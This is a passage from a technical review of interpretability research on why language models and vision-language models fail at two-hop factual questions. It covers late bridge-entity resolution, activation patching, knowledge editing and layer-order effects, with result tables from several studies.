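Shi found a sharper version of this pattern after teaching Qwen3-4B an invented relation, "holiday destination". Supplying the bridge entity at layers 8 to 16 raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, but supplying it at layer 24 or above gave at most 17%.

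In Llama-3-8B, Shi's patch works best up to layer 10. That falls between the average layers where Biran and colleagues could first read the bridge entity in queries the model answered correctly (8.9) and in those it got wrong (11.9), so a delay of three layers could matter. This evidence is only suggestive, because Shi used different queries and a version of the model trained to follow instructions, and Patchscopes readings are only a rough guide to timing.

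Late patches fail even though later tokens still read from the bridge entity's position. To find the layer where this reading ends, Shi took queries that each model answered correctly and blocked all attention to that position from a given layer onward. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking from layer 24 left 99% of the correct answers intact, and blocking from layer 22 left 86%. So when the bridge entity is supplied at layer 15, the final token still reads from it for several more layers, but the model mostly fails to reach the answer.

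The third claim predicts this, but another explanation remains. By layer 15, attention has already been moving information from the description to the final token for many layers, and that information may interfere with the bridge entity that arrives later. Blocking attention to the description until the patched layer would test this. If late patches still failed, the upper layers would be the more likely cause.

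The blocking test also suggests that some correct answers don't depend on this pathway. Even when Shi blocked attention to the bridge entity's position from the early layers upwards, the models lost only 40 to 48% of their correct answers. The remaining correct answers may have come from other words in the description, from information that had already left that position, or from memorised associations.

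### Late bridges and badly formed bridges

A two-hop query can fail even when the model can look up Lennon's spouse, either because the bridge is late, meaning that the right state forms at too high a layer, or because it is badly formed. A badly formed bridge carries some information about Lennon but doesn't resemble the state that the model normally has after reading his name. Later layers may be unable to use it even if it arrives on time.

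Facts added by fine-tuning give the clearest examples. After fine-tuning on the statement that a person is a citizen of Japan, a model names Japan when asked for that person's country. But when asked for that country's head of state, it often names the leader of the person's original country or repeats "Japan". Shi tested 213 questions in which the new fact comes first and the second fact is one the model already knew. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% of them correctly. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 54% of the same questions correctly based on the original facts.

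To measure the form of the bridge entity, Shi compared two states at the same layer $t$:

$$D_t = \frac{\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t$ is the state where the two-hop question describes the person's country, and $e_t$ is the original model's state for Japan in "This is about Japan". A small distance means that the state for the description has become similar to the state for Japan. If the new country merely appeared late, the distance should fall at some higher layer within the reading window. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, where the window ends, the median distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after it, and the distance hadn't fallen at the window's lower layers either.

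When Shi replaced the badly formed state with a clean one at a layer within the window, the accuracy of the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, which shows that the second fact was already available to these models.

The same problem seems to affect facts learned in ordinary training. In the unedited Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 68% with the clean-state patch and 51% when the model composed its own facts without it. The corresponding figures were 57% and 43% for Llama-3-8B, and 58% and 45% for Qwen3-8B. Shi apparently patched in the new entities here, so the two figures for each model would concern different second facts, and some of the gap may come from how reliably the model recalls them. Patching in the true entity gave a smaller gain. On 758 questions about the writers of known works, supplying a clean state for the writer at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy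 from 27% to 39%.

These patches can't distinguish bad form from lateness, because a clean state at layer 8 also fixes the timing if the model would otherwise have resolved the author properly at layer 14. Shi's training experiments separate the two better. He fine-tuned models with an extra term that pulls the description towards a target state at a fixed layer, and changed only the target. When the target was the state for the new entity after reading its name, the three models answered 62 to 71% of the 213 questions. When the target was the vector that makes a model output that name, rescaled to the same length, they answered only 22 to 23%. With an unrelated entity's state, they answered 15 to 23%. Timing alone can't explain the difference, since the layer was the same each time.

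This training method, which Shi calls LEGIBLE, also helped with facts the model already knew. He used it to rewrite the first fact of each chain in Qwen2.5-7B without changing its content, then tested the model on two-hop questions whose second relation wasn't in the training. The model knew both facts behind each question. On wordings that the training hadn't used, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The model trained with LEGIBLE correctly answered 74% of 50 questions that the original model had failed.

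The model probably already had a way to retrieve the second fact for those queries, because nothing in the training taught it that fact. But aligning the state at layer 24 also changes the layers below, so the training may have made the first hop finish earlier as well as in a better form. The result shows that the problem was in the first hop, but not whether the first hop finished too late or in the wrong form.

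Shi also cites vocabulary projection as evidence that the model's own facts have bad form. In 1,302 cases where Qwen2.5-7B knew a work's author, the author's name ranked among the top ten words 78% of the time at the end of "[the work] was written by". In "The person who wrote [the work] died in", it ranked that high at the bridge entity's position in at most 0.1% of cases at any layer from 8 to 26. This evidence is weaker than it looks because vocabulary projection measures a state's readiness to output a name, which is a poor guide to whether the second hop can use the state. Shi's own experiments show that a state can have that readiness and still fail to support the second hop.

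The distinction also affects how to interpret back-patching. Moving a well-formed Lennon state from layer 12 to layer 5 fixes the timing. If the state is badly formed at every layer, moving it down doesn't help unless the repeated layers happen to improve it. This may explain some of the queries that Biran and colleagues couldn't repair. There is also no single distortion to undo. Shi fitted a linear map from bridge entity states to clean states on half of the authors, and it gave no improvement on the other half.

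### Editing the same fact in lower and upper layers

Researchers can also find out which layers supply the second fact by changing it in some layers and not others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with the 28-layer GPT-J in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. They used PMET, an existing editing method that adjusts the weights of chosen MLP sublayers so that the model completes a prompt such as "The capital city of Spain is" with a new answer, in this case Hartford.

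The researchers edited layers 3 to 8 and tested two kinds of two-hop question, with roughly 300 of each. The edited fact, such as the capital of Spain, is the first hop in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" and the second hop in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", where Spain is the bridge entity.

| | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
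|---|---|---|
| Original model, original answer | 50.62% | 41.72% |
| Edited model, new answer | 64.29% | 2.93% |

A model can use a fact edited into its lower layers for the first hop, but almost never for the second. It also keeps using the old fact. On a larger set of questions where the edited facts come at the end of the chain, GPT-J gave the old answer 44.27% of the time before editing and 41.85% after. Some part of the model that the edit left unchanged must still be supplying Madrid.

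Zhang and colleagues conclude that the second hop uses a version of the fact in deeper MLP sublayers. Another explanation is that an edit of this kind responds to a particular input vector, and GPT-J may produce a different vector for Spain when it works the country out from "Barcelona" than when it reads the name. The edit might then fail to take effect even if the second lookup went through the same layers. Shi gives a similar reason for the failures of AlphaEdit, another method that changes early MLP sublayers. Across three newer models, AlphaEdit succeeded on 30 to 58% of two-hop questions when it changed the first fact and on 6 to 12% when it changed the second.

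Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, adds a second edit to layers 16 to 20, using two-hop prompts. Versions with parts removed help separate the effect of the edit's depth from the effect of the prompt's form.

| Edits | Multi-hop accuracy | Single-fact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 3–8, single-fact prompts | 15.94% | 88.21% |
| The same, plus lower layers with two-hop prompts | 15.07% | 99.56% |
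| The same, plus deeper layers with single-fact prompts | 17.69% | 100.00% |
| Deeper layers only, two-hop prompts | 23.14% | 66.59% |
| Layers 3–8 with single-fact prompts, plus layers 16–20 with two-hop prompts | 28.38% | 99.56% |

The large gains required editing the deeper layers with the kind of input they receive in a two-hop query, much like the first remedy in the small models. Using two-hop prompts to edit the lower layers didn't help, which suggests that the mismatch between input vectors isn't the whole problem. Editing the deeper layers with single-fact prompts helped much less than it should have if depth alone were responsible.

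Training can often make a layer produce an answer that it didn't supply before, so a successful edit doesn't prove that layers 16 to 20 held the original fact. Zhang and colleagues have separate evidence that these layers take part in the second hop. Vocabulary projection at the last token showed that the signal for the bridge entity peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the signal for the answer at layers 21 to 24. When they removed the bridge entity from the hidden state at layers 17 to 19, the answer became less probable. Removing it from the output of the MLP sublayers at layers 17 to 21 also weakened the answer in that output, while removing an unrelated word had almost no effect.

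In GPT-J, then, a bridge entity whose signal peaks around layer 16 of 28 can still lead to the right answer. This is compatible with Shi's finding that patches stop helping much earlier, because Shi supplied the bridge entity at the token where the query describes it, and the information still had to move to the final token. Zhang and colleagues measured it after it had reached the final token. Their result rules out the strongest version of the third claim, that layers past the middle can't retrieve facts. It leaves open whether those layers can retrieve the fact that a failed query needs, because Zhang and colleagues studied the mechanism only with facts that GPT-J could already recall.

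## The same failure in models that read images

If a model is shown a photograph of the actor Robin Williams and asked who his spouse is, without being told his name, it has to recognise Williams and then recall whom he married. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats such questions as two-hop queries. The photograph takes the place of "Imagine", Williams is the bridge entity, and his spouse is the answer entity.

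Cohen and colleagues tested five vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos. For each model, they kept only the entities it could name from the picture, then asked factual questions with the entity either named or pictured. Using a picture instead of a name lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points in the four LLaVA-family models, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model, and by 4 points in Qwen2-VL. When the question asked for somebody's spouse or child, a common mistake was to name the pictured person, much as text models often answer with the bridge entity.

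### How an image enters a language model

Many vision-language models join two networks that developers first trained separately. The image encoder divides the picture into patches and produces vectors that describe them. An adapter, usually a small network, then converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for its tokens. The language model processes these image tokens together with the tokens of the question:

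$$f\big([\,W g(X_v),\; H_t\,]\big)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $W$ the adapter, $H_t$ the vectors for the question's tokens, and $f$ the language model.

Image tokens enter the network at the first layer, as a name does, so every layer can process them. But the early MLP sublayers learned to enrich names from text, and an image token may not resemble any name. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared image tokens from three LLaVA models with the vectors for words in the models' vocabularies. The absolute cosine similarity averaged only 0.06 to 0.08.

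Image tokens can carry a lot of information even when they have low similarity to single words. The encoder has already processed the picture, and Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, cite evidence that its output resembles the states text reaches in later layers. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image tokens with text in context instead of isolated words, and finds readable matches at every layer, such as a phrase about a large tower with clocks for a patch of a church tower. That match doesn't show that the model knows which tower it is. Still, the model may have much of what it needs from the start, in a form that its early layers can't use. The bridge entity would then be badly formed, whether or not it was also late.

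### Fourteen models compared

Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 vision-language models on 1,000 valid questions each, drawn from a pool of 15,000 that GPT-4.1 had written about images from Wikipedia. They first asked each model to name the pictured entity and discarded the question if the model got the name wrong. They then compared its answers with those of the text model it was built from, which was given the entity's name. Five of the models are "native", meaning they learned from images and text together from the start and have no separate text model. These were presumably compared with the same model reading the name.

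| Model | Type | Entity named | Entity pictured | Named, chain of thought | Pictured, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | Adapter | 41% | 24% | 45% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
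| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Native | 75% | 71% | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Native | 66% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | 42% | 40% |

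Without chain of thought, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures. Four of those drops were two to four points and could partly be chance. The LLaVA models lost 11 to 18 points, so the failure is large in some models and close to absent in others.

The developers of the LLaVA models continued to train the language model after attaching the encoder, so the comparison also involves two sets of weights, and some of the lost accuracy could be due to forgetting. But Cohen and colleagues gave the name and the picture to the same vision-language model. Forgetting can't explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy still fell from 45% with the name to 28% with the picture.

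### Which sublayers contribute

Venhoff and colleagues then examined five models more closely. Three were LLaVA models with large drops, and the other two, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had almost none. The researchers began with attribution patching, which quickly approximates the effect of restoring one sublayer's output at a time.

For each model they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly. They ran each question normally and again with random noise added to the tokens that identify the entity, meaning the name in the text models and the image tokens in the others. Let $L$ measure how far the noise shifts the model's next-word prediction. The score of a sublayer at one token is

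$$a = \Big|\sum_{d} \frac{\partial L}{\partial H_d^{\text{noisy}}}\,\big(H_d^{\text{clean}} - H_d^{\text{noisy}}\big)\Big|$$

where $H$ is the sublayer's output and $d$ runs over the numbers in that vector. The gradient shows how strongly a small change in each number would affect the prediction, and the bracket shows how much the noise changed that number. A high score means that restoring the clean output would probably make a large difference.

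In the text models, two groups of sublayers had high scores, one in the early layers at the entity's name and the other in the middle and late layers at the last token. Meng and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL. When the entity was shown in an image, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both groups, but the LLaVA models had only the one at the last token.

The LLaVA models apparently don't use early recall for pictured entities. But they had answered these questions correctly, so they can evidently get some facts another way.

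### When the pictured entity becomes available

Venhoff and colleagues measured how early a model identifies a pictured object by training probes, simple linear classifiers that predict the object from the model's hidden states. They used 2,500 images from 50 categories, with a factual question for each, and trained one probe per layer on the average hidden state of the question's tokens. In the three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer.

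These probes read only the question's tokens, so they show when the object's identity reaches those tokens. The image tokens could contain it much earlier, and experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest that they sometimes do.

Researchers ran a model on one picture and, at a chosen layer, replaced all its image-token states with those from a picture of a different entity. The model named the new entity if the replacement came before a certain layer, and the original entity if it came later. The switch came at layer 17 in one version of LLaVA-MORE, layer 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 24 in another version of LLaVA-MORE, all of which have 32 layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacements up to layer 14 always made the new image determine the answer, even when a company logo replaced a person. The image tokens therefore pass on the information that decides the answer around or after the middle of the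 network. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a consistent result. Replacing part of the computation at image tokens with average values did little harm in the first or last layers, but much more once the replacement extended into the middle.

Cohen and colleagues then checked whether the image tokens needed all those layers. They froze the image tokens at an early state up to layer 20, while the question's tokens could still read from them. When the freeze began at the start, one version of LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of the entities it normally recognised, and the other named more than 30%. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more processing and reached similar rates only when the freeze began at about layer 13.

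This let them test directly whether early recognition helps. They separated the entities that LLaVA-MORE could still identify with the image tokens frozen from one of the first five layers from those that needed a later layer. If late recognition caused the failures, the early group should lose less accuracy than the late group when the entity is pictured.

| Version of LLaVA-MORE | Recognised | Entity named | Entity pictured | Drop in points | Share of accuracy lost |
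|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder | early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 41% |
| CLIP encoder | late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 45% |
| SigLIP encoder | early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 44% |
| SigLIP encoder | late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The early group lost slightly more accuracy in percentage points, but slightly less as a share of its accuracy with names, which allows for its better-known entities. Either way, recognising the entity in the first few layers gave the model little advantage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is in the image tokens but doesn't reach the question early enough to help. This is compatible with the probes, but "late" would then describe when the model passes the bridge entity on, or gives it a usable form, rather than when it recognises it.

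### Supplying facts from the text model

If the LLaVA models fail because they skip early recall, giving them the results of that recall should help. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on 100 questions per model that the text model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not.

1. Run the text model and record the outputs of its early MLP sublayers at the entity's name.
2. For each possible starting position in the LLaVA model's input, estimate from gradients how far inserting those outputs there would move the prediction towards the text model's answer.
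3. Insert the outputs at the best position, in all the chosen layers, and let the LLaVA model answer.

This corrected 35% of the failures on average. Inserting the same outputs at a random position corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%.

The 35% is good evidence that facts from early recall are part of what the LLaVA models lack. In the text model's prompt, the name comes before the question, so its MLP outputs at the name can't depend on the question. They contain general information about the entity, and the LLaVA model's later layers still have to select the right fact. However, the figure is higher than it would otherwise be because the researchers reported the best of several layer ranges and chose each position by how well it favoured an answer they knew to be right.

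The random-placement control, which Biran and colleagues' experiments lacked, shows that inserting vectors at random positions can repair about 16% of failures. But the vectors still describe the right entity, so some of these repairs may occur because useful facts happened to be inserted where the model could use them. Measuring the effect of disturbance alone would require inserting vectors for an unrelated entity.

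### Why back-patching did so poorly

Back-patching corrected 13% of failures in these models, against 32 to 66% in the text experiments. The text figures come from searching all layer pairs for each query, whereas Venhoff and colleagues used one fixed arrangement per model. Their result is therefore more comparable to the one Jan and colleagues got with a nearly fixed patch. A full search would almost certainly have corrected more failures.

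The arrangement also limited what the early layers could contribute. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE-8B, the researchers copied image-token states from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11. As they describe it, this replaces the output of every layer in the lower range and discards what those layers compute for the image tokens. The copied states are processed further only from layer 12 upwards. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the destination was layers 13 to 23, so further processing starts at layer 24. The question's tokens can read later image states sooner, but the early MLP sublayers never enrich a resolved entity, and this enrichment is the missing step according to the late-resolution account.

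The 13% therefore implies that moving image states down the network in this way repairs few failures. Other layers might still do better, and the early layers might have been able to recall the facts. Back-patching fell three points below random placement, but this doesn't suggest that repairs in text are luck. The difference is small for about 300 questions, and random placement brought in facts from another model, while back-patching used only the model's own states.

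*Same Task, Different Circuits* tested three vision-language models on five tasks, each with a text version and an image version, and back-patched the image tokens. It tried many layer pairs, and windows of one, three or five neighbouring layers, but used the same best setting for all questions in a task. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text.

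The gains were much smaller on factual recall, the task of naming the sport or instrument a person plays, or the country a landmark is in.

| Model | Entity named | Entity pictured | Gain from back-patching | Best layers | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 points | 11 to 6 | 6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 points | 32 to 18 | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 points | 34 to 20 | 13% |

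The researchers also back-patched the text versions. These already give the names as text, so any gain must come from extra processing. Across all the tasks, the image versions usually gained more. But in factual recall, the task closest to a two-hop query, the text versions gained more for over half of the layer pairs in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Back-patching therefore gives hardly any evidence for this task that image tokens reach a useful state too late.

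Gemma-3-12B lost 14 points here but none in the comparison by Venhoff and colleagues, who discarded misidentified images. The accuracies in *Same Task, Different Circuits* include questions in which the model may not have recognised the person or landmark, and returning a wrong identity to an earlier layer can't correct it. The paper suggests that the small gains may mean better identification is needed.

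### Writing the name first

To test whether chain of thought helps, Venhoff and colleagues asked the vision-language models to describe the image, identify the entity and then answer. The text models also reasoned in writing, so the fair measure is how much the gap between the two kinds of model shrank.

Pixtral-Large-124B went from 12 points behind its text model to 1 point behind, and Pixtral-12B moved ahead of its text model. LLaVA-1.5-13B halved its gap from 16 points to 8. LLaVA-MORE-8B gained five points with pictures, but its text model also gained five, so the gap stayed at 18. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%, while its text model improved from 30% to 35%. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to less structured responses.

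These results are hard to explain on this account, because the LLaVA models are the ones in which the researchers found late resolution. Every model had named the entity correctly when asked for the name alone. If it wrote the same name in its reasoning, early recall should have become possible. Weak models may have failed to follow the longer instructions, but without knowing how often they wrote the right name, one can't tell whether recall still failed after they did.

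### Follow-up work in 2026

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied what happens when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for instance by stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. They used only entities the models could identify and facts the models could recall. When the question named a building, Gemma-3-12B gave the country it had learned 2% of the time and otherwise mostly answered according to the prompt. When the question showed a picture of the building, it gave the learned country 83% of the time. This difference varied greatly between models and questions, and was close to zero for birth years.

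Their explanation also depends on slow resolution, but here it allows recall instead of preventing it. When the question names the entity, its tokens can match the name in the prompt in early layers, which suppresses the MLP sublayers that would recall the old fact. When the entity is pictured, the match comes too late to suppress recall. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, disabling early MLP sublayers at the image tokens pushed the answer towards the prompt's version more than disabling any later ones. So early recall does work for pictures in these models, which agrees with the attribution scores of Venhoff and colleagues.

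In the probing experiment, however, the same two models had recognised objects early. A model can apparently resolve an entity well enough to recall facts about it and still fail to match it to its name in the text. Whether the entity is resolved "late" then depends on what the model has to do with it.

Paraselli and colleagues also used a back-patch that copied image-token states from one layer in the upper half of the network into the first layer, so that nearly every layer processed them again. Remembered answers fell to near the rate for named entities in all three models. This supports the idea that late image states can work much like names, and more strongly than the 13% does. But the measure was the share of remembered answers, which a patch could also lower by damaging recall. Chain of thought didn't reliably remove the difference here either, which remained at 16 to 31 percentage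 points. The difference shrank in Gemma-3-12B only because the model also began to answer from memory more often when the entity was named.

Many wrong answers about pictures come from a failure at the first hop, recognising the pictured entity. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, examined four recent models that reason at length before answering. In 76.3% of the models' errors, the model had mistaken the pictured entity for another, and naming the entity in the question corrected 84.9% of those errors. Such models can write down an entity's name as soon as they recognise the entity, so it makes sense that recognition is the main problem left.

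Missing knowledge also contributes to these failures. In *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered 6% and 11% of the questions in two difficult sets from a photograph, and only 8% and 14% when it had the name. Late resolution can explain at most a small part of failures like these.

### How far this supports the account for text

Venhoff and colleagues compared whole image-reading models with one another, which the text studies did not do with theirs. The three models in which the object's identity reached the question late lost 11 to 18 points, and the two in which it arrived early lost 0 and 2. The LLaVA models can therefore be called late relative to models that do the same task on time. Biran and colleagues compared failed queries with successful ones inside each text model, and found a clear delay in only one of six. The image results support the second claim, that late arrival goes with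 failure, better than any result from text.

However, five models are few, and they differ in much besides timing. The developers of Qwen2.5-VL trained it on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data, far more than a LLaVA model receives. That training could have made recognition earlier, but it could also have taught the model other ways to recall facts from pictures. Following one model through training would better separate these explanations, by showing whether recall improves just as the model starts to recognize the entity earlier in its computation. Cohen and colleagues ran the nearest existing test within a single model, comparing early and late recognition, and found almost no benefit from early recognition.

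Text and image prompts also differ in where the bridge entity comes from. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the language model builds its representation of Lennon in its own layers. A picture of Lennon reaches the model through an encoder and an adapter, so the resulting representation is more likely to mismatch the states that early layers normally receive. Some of the LLaVA models' failures may come from that mismatch and have no counterpart in text.

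## Other explanations of the same failures

According to the late-resolution account, a model answers a two-hop query with two lookups in a fixed order and fails when the second starts too late. Other researchers agree that models often fail to combine facts they know, but question the fixed order, the shortage of layers, or both. Some of their explanations contradict late resolution, while others are compatible with it and suggest why the later layers lack what the second lookup requires.

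### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If the second lookup starts only after the first finishes, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions from MQuAKE, a dataset that chains two, three or four facts. A four-hop question has three bridge entities, and a model that works in sequence would resolve them one after another. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when it also answered every underlying single-fact question correctly, and read the hidden states with Patchscopes. The table gives the mean layer at which each entity first became readable.

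| Model (layers) | Hops | Questions | First bridge entity at t1 | Answer at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (28) | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J (28) | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J (28) | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

The last row is the only one where the answer becomes readable before the first bridge entity, a pattern Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. They also count cases where the answer precedes a later bridge entity. In Llama 3 8B's three-hop questions, for instance, the second bridge entity became readable at t1 only at layer 7.41, well after the answer at t2.

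The two-hop averages follow the expected order in both models, and Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found sequential processing partly because they mostly studied two-hop queries. However, individual questions vary a lot. Among the 258 two-hop questions for which Patchscopes decoded both entities in Llama 3 8B, the answer came first in 37%. The share was 46% for three-hop questions and 70% for four-hop.

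The 37% is hard to interpret. If Patchscopes' first readings were pure noise, the answer would appear before the bridge entity about half the time, so 37% could mean that the model resolves the bridge entity first in most queries and Patchscopes gets the order wrong in the rest. Accidental matches in shallow layers, often with common entities such as countries and cities, could cause such errors.

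Liu and colleagues tried to remove these matches by keeping only the 10% of generated texts most similar to the question. Llama 3 8B's gap on four-hop questions shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they chose that 10% across the whole dataset, and was 0.78 layers when they chose it separately for each question. The answer still came first both times, but a gap of 0.17 layers is too small to be strong evidence.

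The wording of the questions could also make correct answers decodable in early layers. If a question asks for a continent, the vector at t2 may encode little more than "continent" in those layers, and a decoder that turns this into "Europe" will often be right. The decoder could then produce the answer before the model had retrieved any facts.

### Recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues explain their results by extending Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall. In their version, MLP sublayers in the shallow layers recall many related entities at once, some more strongly than others, and attention in the deeper layers extracts the one that answers the question. Recall builds up through the layers at each token and also along the sentence, as each word makes some entities more likely. In the running example, "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" might together lead the model to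 recall Yoko Ono at "is" before it has resolved the bridge entity, Lennon. Liu and colleagues compare this early recall at the last token to intuition.

They write the probability of an answer as a sum over different routes to it. For a two-hop query $x$, the two main terms are

$$P(e_3 \mid x) \approx P(\text{hop} \mid x)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, r_1)\,P(e_3 \mid e_2, r_2) + P(\text{direct} \mid x)\,P(e_3 \mid \text{direct}, x)$$

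The first term represents the sequential route through the bridge entity, and the second represents a direct route that skips it. The first term multiplies more probabilities in a longer chain. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, two steps would succeed 81% of the time and four steps 66%. The direct route would therefore matter more in longer chains, which fits the increase in inversions. Liu and colleagues don't estimate either term for any model, so the equation is only a way to organise the evidence.

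On this view, a model that knows both facts can fail because the full question doesn't trigger strong enough recall of the later fact in the shallow layers, or because the deeper attention sublayers don't raise the answer above its competitors. Liu and colleagues found signs of both problems. In failed questions, they could decode the later entities with Patchscopes less often, and even in the deep layers the answer was often no more prominent at t2 than the bridge entities. This could explain why models so often reply with the bridge entity.

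To test whether early recall affects the prediction, Liu and colleagues ran each question once normally and once with noise added to the first entity's name. They then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing shallow activations at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than replacing them at t1, and the drop grew with the number of hops. Because the noise was added to the first entity's name, these shallow activations must already have contained information about that entity. In Llama 3 8B, replacing activations at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than replacing them at t1.

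In the layer averages, the answer can appear before the first bridge entity in Llama 3 8B but never does in GPT-J. Yet Llama 3 8B's predictions depend little on the early states at the end of the question, and GPT-J's depend on them more. So a model does not necessarily use an answer that Patchscopes can read early.

The recall-and-extract account also changes what back-patching would mean. When a late state from "is" is copied into a lower layer, Liu and colleagues think it strengthens the early signal for Yoko Ono, while Biran and colleagues think it gives the lower layers access to Lennon in time. Both groups attribute the recall to the shallow layers, and neither expects the deep layers to be good at it, but they disagree about whether the model needs to identify Lennon to arrive at Ono.

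An experiment could distinguish between them by removing the representation of Lennon from the late state before copying that state to an earlier layer. If the repair then failed, it must have depended on that representation. Li and colleagues did something similar in unpatched runs of LLaMA-2-7B. They removed the bridge entity from the last token's state in the middle layers, which made the right answer less probable. This supports the sequential route, at least for the queries they tested.

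Liu and colleagues also argue that the benefit of chain of thought is hard to explain if the model processes a question step by step through its layers. Late resolution can explain it, because once the model has written out the bridge entity, every layer can process it.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the two models are fairly small, and they describe the intuition-like signal as a hypothesis. For now, their account is a stronger challenge to sequential processing in long chains than in two-hop queries, where the bridge entity appears first in their averages.

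### Whether longer chains use more layers

If each hop needs its own layers, a question with more hops should use more of the network. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and didn't find it.

They skipped one layer at a time for all tokens up to some point in the answer, and measured how much this changed the computation at the tokens that followed. This gives each layer $l$ an importance $e_l$, from which they calculated a depth score:

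$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

The score is an average layer number, weighted by importance, so it rises when later layers have more influence. Csordás and colleagues calculated it for 20 random MQuAKE questions at each number of hops. It did not rise with the number of hops or, in a separate test, with the difficulty of mathematics problems.

Csordás and colleagues also tested individual prompts by replacing one token's hidden state, at each layer in turn, with an average state that carried no information about the prompt. If the replacement no longer changes the prediction above a certain layer, the model has finished using that token. In Llama 3.1 8B, every token of an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the network, and tokens from later steps did not matter any further up than those from earlier steps. The researchers call the result for a two-hop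 question "somewhat less clear", but again saw no sign of useful computation in the upper half. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, though the number of layers used still didn't depend on how many steps a problem had.

In the Llama models, the upper half of the layers seems mostly to refine the prediction for the next word. Skipping one of those layers affected the current prediction about as much as skipping a lower layer, but had little effect on the layers above it or on later tokens. Consistent with this, vocabulary projection showed the model's final predictions emerging from around the middle layers onwards.

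This evidence supports the late-resolution account in one way and counts against it in another. If the upper half of the network only refines predictions, it would be poorly suited to looking up Lennon's spouse, as the account says. But if the second hop can start only after the first is finished, longer chains should extend further up the network, and Csordás and colleagues found no sign that they do.

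The missing increase is limited evidence. The depth score measures effects on later tokens, so it could largely miss a lookup at t2 that directly determines the next word. The questions were also sampled at random, so they may include some the model failed, and a model that never completes the third hop can't show the extra computation that hop would require. Twenty questions per group is also a small sample for detecting a shift of a few layers.

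Liu and colleagues' success rates provide another check. The table counts only questions for which the model answered all the single-fact questions correctly, and the percentages are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Two-hop questions failed | Three-hop questions failed | Four-hop questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56% of 531 | 73% of 499 | 81% of 220 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% of 1,029 | 59% of 807 | 59% of 672 |

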